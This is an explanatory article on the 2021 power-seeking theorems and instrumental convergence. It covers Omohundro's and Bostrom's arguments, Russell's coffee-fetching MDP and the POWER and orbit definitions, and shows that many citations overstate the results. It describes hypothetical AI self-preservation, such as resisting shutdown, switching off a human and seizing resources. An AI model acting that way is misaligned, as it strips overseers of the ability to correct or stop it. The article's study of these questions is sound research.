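# How the 2021 power-seeking theorems are cited as proof that AI will seek power

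## Agents, rewards and the idea that most goals favour power

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and gathering resources. Researchers who worry about advanced AI have relied on it since 2008, because it suggests that a machine with a harmless goal could still come into conflict with people. For years the case for it rested mostly on examples and informal argument. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which Turner, Smith and colleagues first circulated in 2019, stated part of the thesis mathematically. The version they published in 2021 contains the power-seeking theorems.

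The theorems concern optimal policies, meaning the best possible behaviour for a given goal in a fully specified decision problem. Other writers have cited them as proof of a much larger claim, that AI systems will seek power. But engineers train AI systems with imperfect methods and release them into a world that nobody can write down as a list of states. Whether a writer has reported the theorems correctly is a separate question from whether AI systems will turn out to seek power.

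### Markov decision processes and optimal policies

The theorems use the Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from numerical rewards. In an MDP, an agent sees its current state, picks an action and moves to a next state. The chances of reaching each next state depend only on the current state and the action. A reward function represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to every state.

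Turner's *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* (2019), an informal companion to the paper, uses a game with five states. From the starting state, the agent can go to *candy* or *wait*. From *wait*, it can go to *chocolate* or *hug*. Once it reaches *candy*, *chocolate* or *hug*, it stays there. Suppose the reward function gives 0.6 to *candy*, 0.3 to *chocolate*, 1 to *hug* and nothing to the other two.

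A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. "Take the candy" is one policy in this game, and "wait, then hug" is another. Comparing them requires a decision about how much later rewards count. The discount rate, written $\gamma$ and lying between 0 and 1, makes that decision: a reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ times its face value. The value of a policy is the expected sum of these discounted rewards,

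$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s_0) + \gamma R(s_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2) + \dots\right].$$

The candy policy earns 0.6 on every step after the start, for a discounted total of $0.6\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The hug policy earns nothing while the agent waits and then 1 on every later step, for a total of $\gamma^2/(1-\gamma)$. The candy policy earns more at $\gamma = 0.5$ (0.6 versus 0.5), and the hug policy earns more at $\gamma = 0.9$ (8.1 versus 5.4). The two totals are equal at $\gamma = 0.6$.

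An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats on the given reward function and discount rate. The definition doesn't specify how to find such a policy. A trained policy is the behaviour that a learning process actually produces, and it can be much worse. For example, a program might start the game with no information about the rewards and repeat whichever move has earned the most so far. If its first move happens to be candy, it earns 0.6 a step and eats candy for ever, even at a discount rate that makes waiting for the hug worth 50% more. Designers guard against this by making the program try other moves at random, which works well in a game of five states. In chess, let alone in an office or on the internet, no program can try everything, so it has to generalise from the small part of the problem it has encountered, and the resulting policy may or may not be close to optimal.

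### Instrumental convergence and its two halves

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the idea its first well-known form. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), published in conference proceedings in 2008, argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", or tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro presented the argument in March 2008. The transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), begins with the example of a chess-playing robot that, unless its builders take great care, will resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources.

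Omohundro argued that an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste its fuel, and others can exploit it. A system able to modify itself therefore has reason to remove such flaws, and the limit of that process is an agent that maximises expected utility (a numerical score of how desirable each outcome is, weighted by probability). If such an agent's goal is to play chess, it can't do so while switched off, so being off scores very low. Space, time, energy and matter help with almost all goals, so the agent will seek more of them. Omohundro thought these pressures applied whether engineers built the system from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms.

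The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its name and usual wording. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that attaining several instrumental values would raise an agent's chances of realising its goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug. He pointed out that most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

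Bostrom also attached conditions that later retellings tend to omit. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy. An agent may find that collecting resources isn't worth the effort if it has no easy way to do so, or if rivals have already taken everything within reach. But he thought that even a modest goal could support unlimited acquisition if acquiring resources took no effort. For example, an agent told to make 32 paperclips could go on using resources forever to check that there really were 32.

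The words "implying that" join two claims. The first is that power would help with many goals. This claim is about goals and circumstances, and it can be true even if nobody seeks power, just as money would help with most plans even in a town where nobody tries to earn any. The second is that agents will therefore pursue power. This claim is about behaviour and needs more support. The agent must have a final goal that bears on its situation, recognise that power would serve that goal, judge that pursuing power is worth the sacrifices involved, and act accordingly. Bostrom's definition of "intelligence" as, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning covers part of this, but it doesn't settle whether a particular machine has a final goal in the required sense.

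Omohundro's own phrasing also shifted from prediction to advice. In the 2008 talk, the robot *will* try to stop you from turning it off. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) says that if you want to play good chess, and being off means no chess, you *should* try to stay on.

An optimal policy takes whatever actions best serve its reward function, so if gaining power serves that function best, the policy gains power. A theorem about optimal policies can therefore establish a version of the claim that gaining power serves most goals, and the assumption of optimality then implies that the policy will act accordingly. A trained policy may not be optimal, so the claim that it will gain power needs a separate argument.

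### An earlier formal model

Before Turner and his co-authors, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) tried to support Omohundro's intuitions mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. Both worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

Their model universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step the agent acts in each region, and the resources it allocates to a region determine which actions it can take there. Its utility is the sum of the scores for each region's final state, and it carries out the feasible plan with the highest total. The agent may be indifferent to a region, meaning that the region's state never affects the score, but it still might not leave that region alone.

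An agent that is indifferent to a region usually won't leave it alone. Suppose the agent can run an operation there that yields new resources without a permanent loss, as solar panels eventually generate more energy than was used to make them. Let $u$ be the best score the agent could achieve in all the other regions without additional resources. If the resources from the operation would support a plan elsewhere that scores more than $u$, then every optimal plan includes at least one resource-yielding action in the region, because a plan that extracts nothing there can score at most $u$ elsewhere. Another theorem shows that this conclusion still holds for an agent that cares a little about the region, if the gain elsewhere exceeds the most that the region's state could matter to it.

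In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's example, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn an intact bit to gain one unit of energy, which ruins the bit permanently, or use one unit to flip a 0 to a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If there are enough 0s elsewhere at the start, every optimal plan burns all or all but one of the bits in the region the agent is indifferent to. Benson-Tilsen and Soares then suppose that humans live in that region.

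They wrote that the theorems are not mathematically difficult and would look trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious. The agent maximises exactly, which no practical algorithm can do in a realistic environment, so the result "may have little bearing" on the strategies that a particular bounded algorithm would find. The agent also stands outside its universe, so the model handles self-preservation awkwardly. Yet they concluded that it is clear that powerful AI systems will not avoid these incentives by default, which goes well beyond what a theorem about exact maximisers can support by itself.

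Turner objected to a different assumption in the model, which he described as utility functions depending on "resources". He asked what resources are and why an AI's utility function must depend on them. The dependence is indirect: utility is assigned to the states of regions, and resources matter because they unlock actions. But the modeller still has to specify in advance what counts as a resource, and having more resources never removes an option, so it is not very surprising that an agent gathers them. Turner wanted to start from reward functions with no structure and see whether anything like power-seeking emerged.

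### The public argument of 2019

The informal thesis was still in dispute. In *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström (2018) looked for weaknesses in the theory from four directions. A more public dispute began on 26 September 2019, when Scientific American published *Don't Fear the Terminator* by the neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher at Facebook. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate because the two went together in primate evolution. In their view, animals got their survival instinct from natural selection, which AI systems never went through, so AI systems had no need to develop one and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people choose.

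LeCun posted the article on Facebook, where other researchers disputed it. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019) is a transcript of the exchange. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, replied with an MDP in which the agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a human will switch the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The optimal policy is to press the button, even though nobody has given the agent hatred, ambition or a survival instinct.

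Russell called this a simple mathematical observation, and it is if pressing the button doesn't reduce the agent's reward. If pressing it delays the coffee by one step and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the coffee loses a tenth of its value, and a one per cent risk of interruption would not justify the delay. Still, to refute the idea that self-protective behaviour must come from an instinct, Russell needed only one MDP in which it appears without any human-like drive, and such MDPs are easy to build.

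It did not answer Zador's complaint that the example is atypical. He pointed out that a robot that attacks people risks retaliation, and that an all-powerful robot would have endless other ways of protecting its off switch. He guessed that the scenarios in which killing everyone is optimal are "close to a set of measure 0", or vanishingly rare. Russell replied that switching off the human is the optimal solution in the MDP as he had defined it. Zador answered that $X = 642$, $Y = -638$ solves $X + Y = 4$ but is hardly the natural solution. Russell's argument covered only one environment with one reward function, and Zador did not say how to count the scenarios he called rare.

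LeCun objected mainly on engineering grounds. He said he understood instrumental convergence but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where people clever enough to build a superintelligent machine would foolishly give it a bad objective with no safeguards. He said designers could add terms to the objective and correct it when something went wrong. Russell answered that companies already deploy systems with the wrong objective, such as social media platforms that maximise clicks. LeCun replied that Facebook had noticed and changed course. Yoshua Bengio, also an AI researcher, thought the disagreement came down to whether people can handle the mismatch between a machine's objective and human values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador would accept a 99.9% chance of success and Russell would not.

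Mathematics could partly address Zador's question about typicality, though no theorem about MDPs could establish how careful engineers will be. One could fix an environment, consider all possible reward functions instead of one picked by either side of the debate, define power without listing resources in advance, and compare how many goals favour each option. Turner and colleagues took this approach. In their introduction, they cite LeCun and Zador's article for the possibility that the fear of power-seeking AI is mere anthropomorphism, and present their mathematics as a way to clarify the dispute.

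The same introduction leaves the step from optimal policies to "learned, real-world policies" to future work. LeCun had raised this point late in the Facebook thread. He wrote that essentially no AI system at the time was autonomous, and that engineers trained each one in advance to optimise an objective, after which it carried out its task without regard to that objective.

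## What the theorems of 2021 prove

Checking Zador's guess about rarity requires a definition of power and a way to count goals. An early version of the paper, *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), had both, but it counted goals on the assumption that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. The 2021 version counts goals differently, without that assumption.

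Three of the paper's results matter most here. Proposition 6.9, about keeping options open, holds at every discount rate but needs a symmetry that few environments have. Theorem 6.13 and Corollary 6.14 apply to many more environments, but only to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. The result about shutdown comes from Corollary 6.14.

### A number for power

The paper's running example has eight states. At the start, the agent has three moves. It can shut down permanently, enter the left hall, which leads to rooms A and B, or enter the right hall, which leads to rooms C and D. Once it has chosen a side, it can't go back. In room A the agent can stay or move to B, but from B it has to go straight back to A. On the right it can stay in C, stay in D, or move between them.

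Going right seems to leave the agent with the most choice, and shutting down with the least. POWER (the capitals distinguish the formal quantity from the everyday word) turns this impression into a number: how well an optimal agent can do from a state, averaged over a range of reward functions. Write $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ for the value of an optimal policy that starts in state $s$ with reward function $R$, and let $\mathcal{D}$ be a probability distribution over reward functions. Then

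$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over its current reward. The factor in front turns a discounted total, which grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, into a weighted average of the rewards from the next step onwards.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent draw, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down has only one future, with an expected reward of 1/2, so shutdown has POWER 1/2. An agent in room C can settle in whichever of C and D has the higher reward. The expected value of the larger of two uniform draws is 2/3, so C has POWER 2/3 at every discount rate.

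Room A takes a little more work. Let $a$ and $b$ be the rewards of A and B. If $a$ is at least as large as $b$, the agent stays put and earns $a$ on every step. If $b$ is larger, the best plan is to shuttle between the rooms, earning $b, a, b, a$ and so on, which has a discounted average of $(b+\gamma a)/(1+\gamma)$. A single expression, $(\max(a,b)+\gamma a)/(1+\gamma)$, covers both cases. Taking its expectation gives

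$$\text{POWER}(A,\gamma) = \frac{2/3+\gamma/2}{1+\gamma}.$$

For a very impatient agent this is close to 2/3, because only the next step matters and A, like C, offers two. As $\gamma$ rises to 1 it falls to 7/12, or about 0.58, because the agent cannot settle in B. The two halls have the same POWER as A and C, since they offer the same next moves.

POWER has other sensible properties. In environments with eight states and rewards drawn from a uniform distribution, its highest possible value is 8/9, for a state from which the agent can reach every state in one step and stay there. If the agent must pass through a corridor of states before its first real choice, POWER is closer to the average reward. If the agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, their POWER differs by at most $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, which is about 0.01 at $\gamma = 0.99$. For a patient agent, large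 drops in POWER therefore come from moves it can't undo.

An older measure, information-theoretic empowerment, reduces in a simple deterministic world to the logarithm of the number of states the agent could reach in exactly $n$ steps. The choice of $n$ matters, and Turner and colleagues give an example in which the result keeps alternating between even and odd $n$. Calculating POWER requires no such choice beyond the discount rate, and no list of resources. Its definition also doesn't include other agents, so a gain in POWER isn't automatically a loss for anyone else.

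One action is POWER-seeking compared with another if the states it leads to have higher expected POWER. In the example, going right is POWER-seeking compared with going left. This alone doesn't establish that going right is optimal.

### Counting goals by rearranging them

No reward function favours power in every environment, and for any action, some reward function favours it. So Turner and colleagues compare a reward function with its rearrangements, which assign the same reward values among the states in every possible way. The set of all these rearrangements is the reward function's orbit.

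Suppose a patient agent can end up in shutdown or in one of two other end states, X and Y. The rewards 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to these three states, one to each, in six ways.

| Shutdown | X | Y | Best end state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shutdown |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shutdown |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | X |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | X |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Y |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Y |

Shutdown is best in two of the six arrangements, and one of the other two end states is best in the remaining four. Any three different rewards give the same split, because shutdown gets the highest reward in a third of the arrangements. With ten other end states instead of two, shutdown would be best in one-eleventh of the arrangements.

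Turner and colleagues define "most" through this kind of comparison. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be two quantities that depend on the reward function, such as the POWER of two different states. The statement $f_1 \geq_{\text{most}} f_2$ means that, for every reward function $R$,

$$\left|\{R' \in \text{orbit}(R) : f_1(R') > f_2(R')\}\right| \;\geq\; \left|\{R' \in \text{orbit}(R) : f_1(R') < f_2(R')\}\right|.$$

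In every orbit, $f_1$ must be the larger quantity in at least as many arrangements as it is the smaller, and ties are not counted. The definition also applies to probability distributions over reward functions, where the orbit of a distribution is the set of all distributions obtained from it by permuting the states.

This requirement is strong in one way, because it covers the orbit of every reward function, so a sceptic can't avoid it by proposing an unusual one. If a distribution already treats all states alike, as with independent uniform rewards, rearranging the states doesn't change it. Its orbit then has one member, and the requirement reduces to an ordinary comparison of probabilities. The 2019 version of the paper used distributions of this kind. It found that, in a grid from a standard AI textbook, 10/11 of reward functions have optimal policies that avoid one particular terminal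 state, provided the agent is patient enough.

The requirement is also weaker than the word "most" suggests, because a tie is enough. Take the eight-state environment and a reward function that gives 1 to a single state and 0 to the rest. Its orbit has eight members. Going left is the only optimal move in three of them (when the reward is in the left hall, A or B), and going right is the only optimal move in three others. Shutting down is best in one, and in the last, where the reward is at the start, all three moves are equally good. The orbit is split evenly between left and right, but under the definition it still counts in favour of "most reward functions favour going right". A constant reward function is a simpler example, because its orbit has one member and every action is optimal.

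These comparisons also can't be chained together. Most distributions in an orbit may give shutdown less POWER than room A, and most may give A less than C, without most of them satisfying both inequalities, because the two majorities may not contain all the same distributions.

### Keeping options open

Proposition 6.9 compares two actions in the same state. It describes the possible futures after each action with visit distributions, which record how much discounted time a policy spends in each state. In the candy game, the policy "wait, then hug" gives a weight of 1 to the starting state, $\gamma$ to *wait* and $\gamma^2/(1-\gamma)$ to *hug*. The policy's value is the sum of each state's weight times its reward.

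Let $F_a$ be the set of visit distributions open to the agent if it takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $F_{a'}$ the set if it takes $a'$. Then $F_a$ contains a copy of $F_{a'}$ if swapping some states in pairs turns every member of $F_{a'}$ into a member of $F_a$. Informally, for anything the agent could do after $a'$, it could do something equivalent after $a$. When this holds, the proposition gives two results for every $\gamma$ from 0 to 1.

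1. If the agent can never return to $s$ after taking $a'$, then
$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{POWER}(s_a,\gamma)\right] \geq_{\text{most}} \mathbb{E}\left[\text{POWER}(s_{a'},\gamma)\right],$$
where $s_a$ and $s_{a'}$ are the next states.
2. If $a$ and $a'$ (or actions with identical effects) are the only ways to get from $s$ to the states that lie beyond them, then
$$\mathbb{P}(s,a,\gamma) \geq_{\text{most}} \mathbb{P}(s,a',\gamma),$$
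where $\mathbb{P}(s,a,\gamma)$ is the probability that $a$ is optimal. For a single reward function this is 1 or 0.

If $a$ also offers an extra plan that is the best available for at least one reward function, the reversed statements are false for $\gamma$ strictly between 0 and 1, so the advantage runs in one direction only.

In the eight-state environment, let $a$ be going right and $a'$ going left. Swapping the left hall with the right hall, A with C, and B with D turns every route on the left into a possible route on the right. The same swap doesn't turn every route on the right into a possible route on the left, because the agent can settle in D but not in B. So going right tends to be both POWER-seeking and optimal, compared with going left.

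The proof matches up arrangements in pairs. Write $V_{\text{left}}(R)$ and $V_{\text{right}}(R)$ for the best values the agent can get on each side, and $R^\phi$ for the reward function after the swap. Suppose that $R$ favours going left. Then

$$V_{\text{right}}(R^\phi) \;\geq\; V_{\text{left}}(R) \;>\; V_{\text{right}}(R) \;\geq\; V_{\text{left}}(R^\phi).$$

The first inequality holds because the rewards that were on the left are now on the right, where the agent can collect them in all the same ways and perhaps more. The last one holds because the rewards that were on the right are now on the left, where there are fewer ways to collect them. So $R^\phi$ favours going right. Different reward functions have different partners under the swap, so at least as many members of an orbit favour right as favour left. The second condition in the proposition keeps other actions from affecting this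 comparison. Here the swap doesn't change the shutdown state, so shutting down is worth the same before and after.

Going right is optimal for more reward functions than going left because, in some pairs, it is optimal for both members. Suppose that D has reward 1, A has reward 0.7 and every other state has 0. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the best plan on the right is worth 8.1 and the best plan on the left is worth 5.67. After the swap, B has reward 1 and C has 0.7. The agent could go left for the larger reward, but it would have to leave B on every other step, so that plan is worth only 4.26. Going right and staying in C is worth 5.67, so it is still better.

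Turner and colleagues also describe a robot in a room with a vase. Breaking the vase removes options and creates none, so Proposition 6.9 suggests that optimal policies tend not to break it immediately. But they say the symmetries the proposition requires are hard to satisfy. The two sets of futures must match exactly, including when each state is visited. The proposition therefore doesn't apply to shutdown in the eight-state environment, because an agent that shuts down reaches its final state after one step, while every other final state is at least two steps away.

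### Where the agent ends up

Theorem 6.13 avoids the problem of timing because its agents maximise average reward per step over an infinite future, which corresponds to $\gamma = 1$. A thousand bad steps on the way to a good place don't lower that average.

Only the share of time that the agent spends in each state in the limit counts. The paper calls this distribution of time a recurrent state distribution, or RSD. From the start of the eight-state environment, the agent can bring about six RSDs. In the long run, it can stay in shutdown, A, C or D, or it can alternate between A and B or between C and D. Alternating between C and D is never strictly better than staying in the better of the two, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

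Take two sets of long-run patterns, $K$ and $K'$. Suppose that $K$ contains a copy of $K'$, in the same sense of swapping states in pairs. Suppose also that the patterns in $K$ and $K'$ share no states with any other pattern that is the unique best for some reward function. Then

$$\mathbb{P}(K,\text{average}) \geq_{\text{most}} \mathbb{P}(K',\text{average}).$$

Each side is the probability that some policy with a pattern in that set maximises average reward. If $K$ has a useful pattern left over after the matching, the reversed statement is again false.

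In this example, $K'$ contains only shutdown and $K$ contains the patterns on the right. Swapping shutdown with C turns the pattern in $K'$ into one of the patterns in $K$, and $K$ still has D left over, so average-optimal policies tend to end up on the right rather than in shutdown. If rewards are independent and uniform, shutting down is best for about 24% of reward functions, going left for 29% and going right for 47%. Before rounding, the share for going right is exactly double the share for shutdown, because C and D are each as likely as shutdown to have the highest reward.

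This kind of symmetry is easier to find than the kind in Proposition 6.9. For example, if a robot can move freely among three similar rooms, the long-run patterns divide into three matching sets, one for each room.

Corollary 6.14 is the special case needed for shutdown. A 1-cycle is a state in which the agent can remain for ever. Suppose that the agent can be certain of reaching and keeping at least two different 1-cycles, $x$ and $y$. Write $e_x$ for the pattern of spending all one's time in $x$, and $\text{RSD}(s)$ for all the patterns available from $s$. Then

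$$\mathbb{P}\left(\text{RSD}(s)\setminus\{e_x\},\text{average}\right) \geq_{\text{most}} \mathbb{P}\left(\{e_x\},\text{average}\right).$$

Most reward functions make it optimal to end up somewhere other than $x$. The proof swaps the rewards of $x$ and $y$, so $y becomes the unique best place to end up whenever $x$ was before the swap. If a third 1-cycle is available, the reverse claim, that most reward functions make it optimal to end up at $x$, is false.

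The corollary applies equally to shutdown, C, D and every other state where the agent could stay for ever. For any one of these states, most reward functions favour ending up somewhere else, because that state is only one of many.

### Shutdown and Pac-Man

For most reward functions, the corollary rules out only that a robot will end up idling permanently in the centre of a room. The robot might still cross the centre many times. Concluding from this that it would avoid shutdown takes two more steps.

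Modellers usually represent shutdown as a terminal state, which the agent can enter but never leave. Most reward functions make it average-optimal to end up elsewhere, which requires never entering that state. It follows that if the agent can prevent its own deactivation and has at least one other place where it can settle, average-optimal policies tend to prevent deactivation.

Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. They keep the rules of movement but consider many possible reward functions in place of the game's score. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters a terminal "game over" state that displays the final position. In their example, a ghost is directly to the player's left. Going left leads to one terminal state, while the other directions leave thousands of long-run patterns open. By Corollary 6.14,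 most reward functions make it average-optimal not to go left, although most of them look nothing like the game's real score.

The illustration is about dying immediately. A later death in another corner of the maze leaves a different final position, so it is a different terminal state and one of the thousands of alternatives. A reward function that gives its highest reward to that later death counts towards the majority for which avoiding the ghost on the left is optimal, even though the player still dies.

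The result for shutdown also depends on how many shutdown states the modeller includes. If there were a thousand distinguishable shutdown states and only two ways of staying on, Theorem 6.13 would imply that optimal policies tend to shut down. Philosophers later raised this dependence as an objection.

### When more POWER is the wrong choice

An appendix to the paper shows that the definition of POWER does not by itself imply that optimal policies seek it, even though POWER measures how well an optimal agent can do.

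A small road map reproduces the appendix's numbers. From the starting point, one road leads north to a town where the traveller can settle, and another leads north-east to a junction that leads on to two more such towns. A road also runs from the northern town to the junction, so a traveller who goes north can still reach all three towns, while one who goes north-east can reach only two. With uniform rewards and $\gamma$ approaching 1, the northern town has POWER 3/4 (the expected value of the largest of three draws) and the junction has 2/3.

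But going north is optimal for only 1/3 of reward functions, and going north-east for 2/3. If the best town is one of the two beyond the junction, going north-east is better because the route through the northern town is a detour. Going north is better only if the northern town is the best.

POWER averages the value of the options that a state keeps open, including those the agent could have reached more directly. The probability that an action is optimal depends on how often it beats the alternatives, regardless of the margin. Turner's 2022 doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, reprints the counterexample along with the theorems.

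The two measures do agree at a fork where each action leads to its own separate set of long-run patterns and one set contains a copy of the other. The action with the larger set then tends both to have more POWER and to be average-optimal. Turner and colleagues think such forks are reasonably common wherever actions are irreversible. So optimal policies tend to seek power under the theorems' conditions, but not in all MDPs.

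### The conditions

- The environment has finitely many states, the agent always knows which one it is in, and rewards attach to states.
- The agent follows an optimal policy.
- The environment has the right symmetry. Proposition 6.9 and Theorem 6.13 need an exact copy of one set of futures inside another, and enough separation from everything else for the swap to leave the other options alone. Corollary 6.14 needs at least one alternative 1-cycle that the agent can be sure of reaching.
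- For Theorem 6.13, Corollary 6.14 and the result about shutdown, the agent maximises average reward.
- Every member of an orbit counts equally.

Attaching rewards to states is a choice about what counts as a goal. An agent that cares about how it reached a state, for example whether it kept a promise on the way, fits this format only if the states record the history. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) instead uses finite decision trees and lets the agent value final outcomes in any way. The 2021 theorems also assume that the agent knows its state and acts optimally. Turner and Tadepalli wrote in a follow-up paper that the real world isn't fully observable and that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal.

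The assumption of optimality affects POWER itself as well as behaviour. It would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery because there is a policy by which you buy the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with an environment that has $10^{10^{10}}$ actions. In one state, half of the actions lead to one end state and half to another. In a second state, one action leads to a third end state, one action to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. The second state has higher POWER because three end states can be reached from it rather than two. But an agent that learns by trial and error will practically never find either of the two rare actions, so the second state in effect offers it only one end state, and it is better off in the first. Turner and colleagues define a variant of POWER for such agents, but the theorems use the original.

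Randomness can easily break the symmetry. Suppose a machine has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking down permanently at each step, whatever it does. It is certain to break down eventually, so every policy leads to the same long-run pattern and has the same average reward. The machine can't be sure of settling anywhere else, so Corollary 6.14 doesn't apply. An agent that discounts the future might still have reason to avoid being switched off, but showing this would need a different argument.

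The restriction to average reward is easy to lose. The abstract that Turner and colleagues published keeps it, attaching the words "when maximizing average reward" to the claim about larger sets of terminal states. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a critical paper with a careful summary of the model, drops it. He applies the rule about keeping options open to the eight-state environment and concludes that going left tends to beat shutting down at any discount rate. (A footnote explains that he leaves Corollary 6.14 out to spare readers the mathematics.)

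One orbit refutes the stronger version. Each of its eight reward functions gives 0 to one state and 1 to the other seven. For any $\gamma$ strictly between 0 and 1, going left is better than shutting down if the 0 falls on shutdown, and shutting down is better if it falls on the left hall or on room A. In the other five arrangements the two are equally good, since an agent that goes left can stay in A. Shutting down is therefore better in two arrangements and going left in only one. With average reward, a 0 in the left hall no longer matters, so each option is better in one arrangement, which the theorem allows.

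Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes continuously as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at $\gamma = 1$ also does so at discount rates close enough to 1. They leave to future work the corresponding step for optimality, from average reward to $\gamma$ slightly below 1.

The definition of "most" counts every arrangement equally, and the theorems need nothing more. But a designer doesn't pick a reward function by shuffling numbers among states. Someone who wants a machine to accept being switched off will aim for one of the two arrangements in the table that give shutdown the 3, and if they succeed, the other four don't affect what an optimal policy does. According to a footnote in the paper, some members of an orbit may be more likely than others to be specified. Getting from "at least half of the arrangements" to "at least an even chance" therefore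 requires an added premise about how people or training processes choose among them.

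## How the authors worded and qualified their result, 2019 to 2023

Turner and his co-authors posted ten versions of the paper on arXiv, an online archive of research papers, between 2019 and January 2023, and reworded their claim several times. Writers who cited the paper in different years were working from different theorems and abstracts. Some of the loosest retellings resemble something Turner himself once wrote.

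### The unconditional claim

In the informal post that accompanied the first version, Turner claimed unconditionally that optimal policies tend to seek power, because he had misinterpreted one of his own results. Two other researchers, Vanessa Kosoy and Rohin Shah, pointed out the mistake, and Turner quickly corrected the post. For a while he wondered whether another result might prove it in general, but by the time he rewrote the post about a year later, he knew the claim was false.

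The rewritten post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, includes a counterexample in which the agent chooses between a state where it must stay forever and a state that leads on to others. If most states have high rewards and a few have very low ones, staying in one place earns a single reward, which is usually high. Moving on earns a weighted average of several rewards, which one bad state can lower. So most reward functions can favour the dead end, even though it leaves the agent with no choices.

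The claim that Turner withdrew is, word for word, the title of the 2021 paper.

Turner also changed his terminology after Andrew Critch, a co-author of the published paper, asked him what was converging, since an optimal policy doesn't develop over time. He switched to "robustly instrumental" and later went back to "convergently instrumental". Critch's question is still a good one. In the post, an action is convergently instrumental if it is more likely to be optimal than the alternative, given some distribution over reward functions. This definition involves no learning, but someone who knows the phrase from Omohundro or Bostrom may take it to describe behaviour that AI systems settle into as they learn.

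### From independent rewards to orbits

The rewritten post explains version 6 of the paper, which still assumed that rewards are independent and identically distributed (IID) across states, so that no state is more likely than another to be the best.

Turner's noughts-and-crosses example shows how much the result depends on the assumption about how rewards are distributed. The agent has six possible moves. Five would end the game at once, and the sixth would continue it and leave five other final positions within reach. The rewards are unrelated to winning, and each of the ten final positions is equally likely to have the highest reward. If the agent cares enough about the future, the sixth move is optimal for 50% of reward functions and each of the others for 10%.

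Turner wrote that without the IID assumption one could have "silly situations", such as a world in which only candy ever carries a reward. He said he did not expect rewards to be IID for realistic tasks, and presented the theorems as basic theory to start from. But later in the same post he concluded that in "any MDP representing a real-world task" that contains a shutdown state, avoiding that state is convergently instrumental.

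Turner's sentence about real-world tasks doesn't follow from the theorems he was explaining. The argument for it treats shutdown as one final state among many, each equally likely to be the best. That equal likelihood comes from the IID assumption, which Turner expected to fail for real-world tasks. A little further on, he added another condition, that the modeller represents hard shutdown as a single terminal state. Readers who take away only the sentence will miss both restrictions.

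Version 7, from mid-2021, replaced the IID assumption with orbits. That July, Turner added a note to the post saying that the theorems no longer needed IID rewards. For any reward function on the noughts-and-crosses board, at least as many rearrangements of its values among the states favour prolonging the game as favour any given move that ends it. This result covers far more goals than version 6 did, but a share of an orbit is only a count of arrangements, not a probability like the 50% that version 6 derived from its assumed distribution.

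The abstract of version 7 made this difference less clear. In version 6, Turner and his co-authors had described sufficient conditions with respect to "a class of neutral reward function distributions". In version 7, they wrote that one should expect optimal policies to seek power in environments with certain symmetries "for most prior beliefs one might have about the agent's reward function", including when the reward function is already known.

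In the theorems, "most prior beliefs" means at least half of the rearrangements of any given belief, after setting ties aside, though the phrase could be read as most of the beliefs that sensible people might hold. An engineer who believes that the designers gave shutdown the highest reward has no reason to expect an optimal policy to avoid it, even if most rearrangements of that belief favour avoiding it. Anyone who knows the reward function can work out the optimal policy directly.

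In the version published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, Turner and colleagues stopped phrasing the claim as a belief and wrote that "most reward functions make it optimal to seek power" in these environments. They also narrowed another claim. In the version 7 abstract, they had applied the result about larger sets of terminal states to any discount rate sufficiently close to 1, and in the body they had argued that a strict advantage at $\gamma = 1$ carries over to such rates, both for POWER and for the probability of being optimal. In the published paper, they made that argument only for POWER, and the abstract covers only average reward.

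### The objections of 2021

One commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work, argued with Turner at length about both versions. The commenter's main complaint was that the abstract's claims were stronger than the theorems justified.

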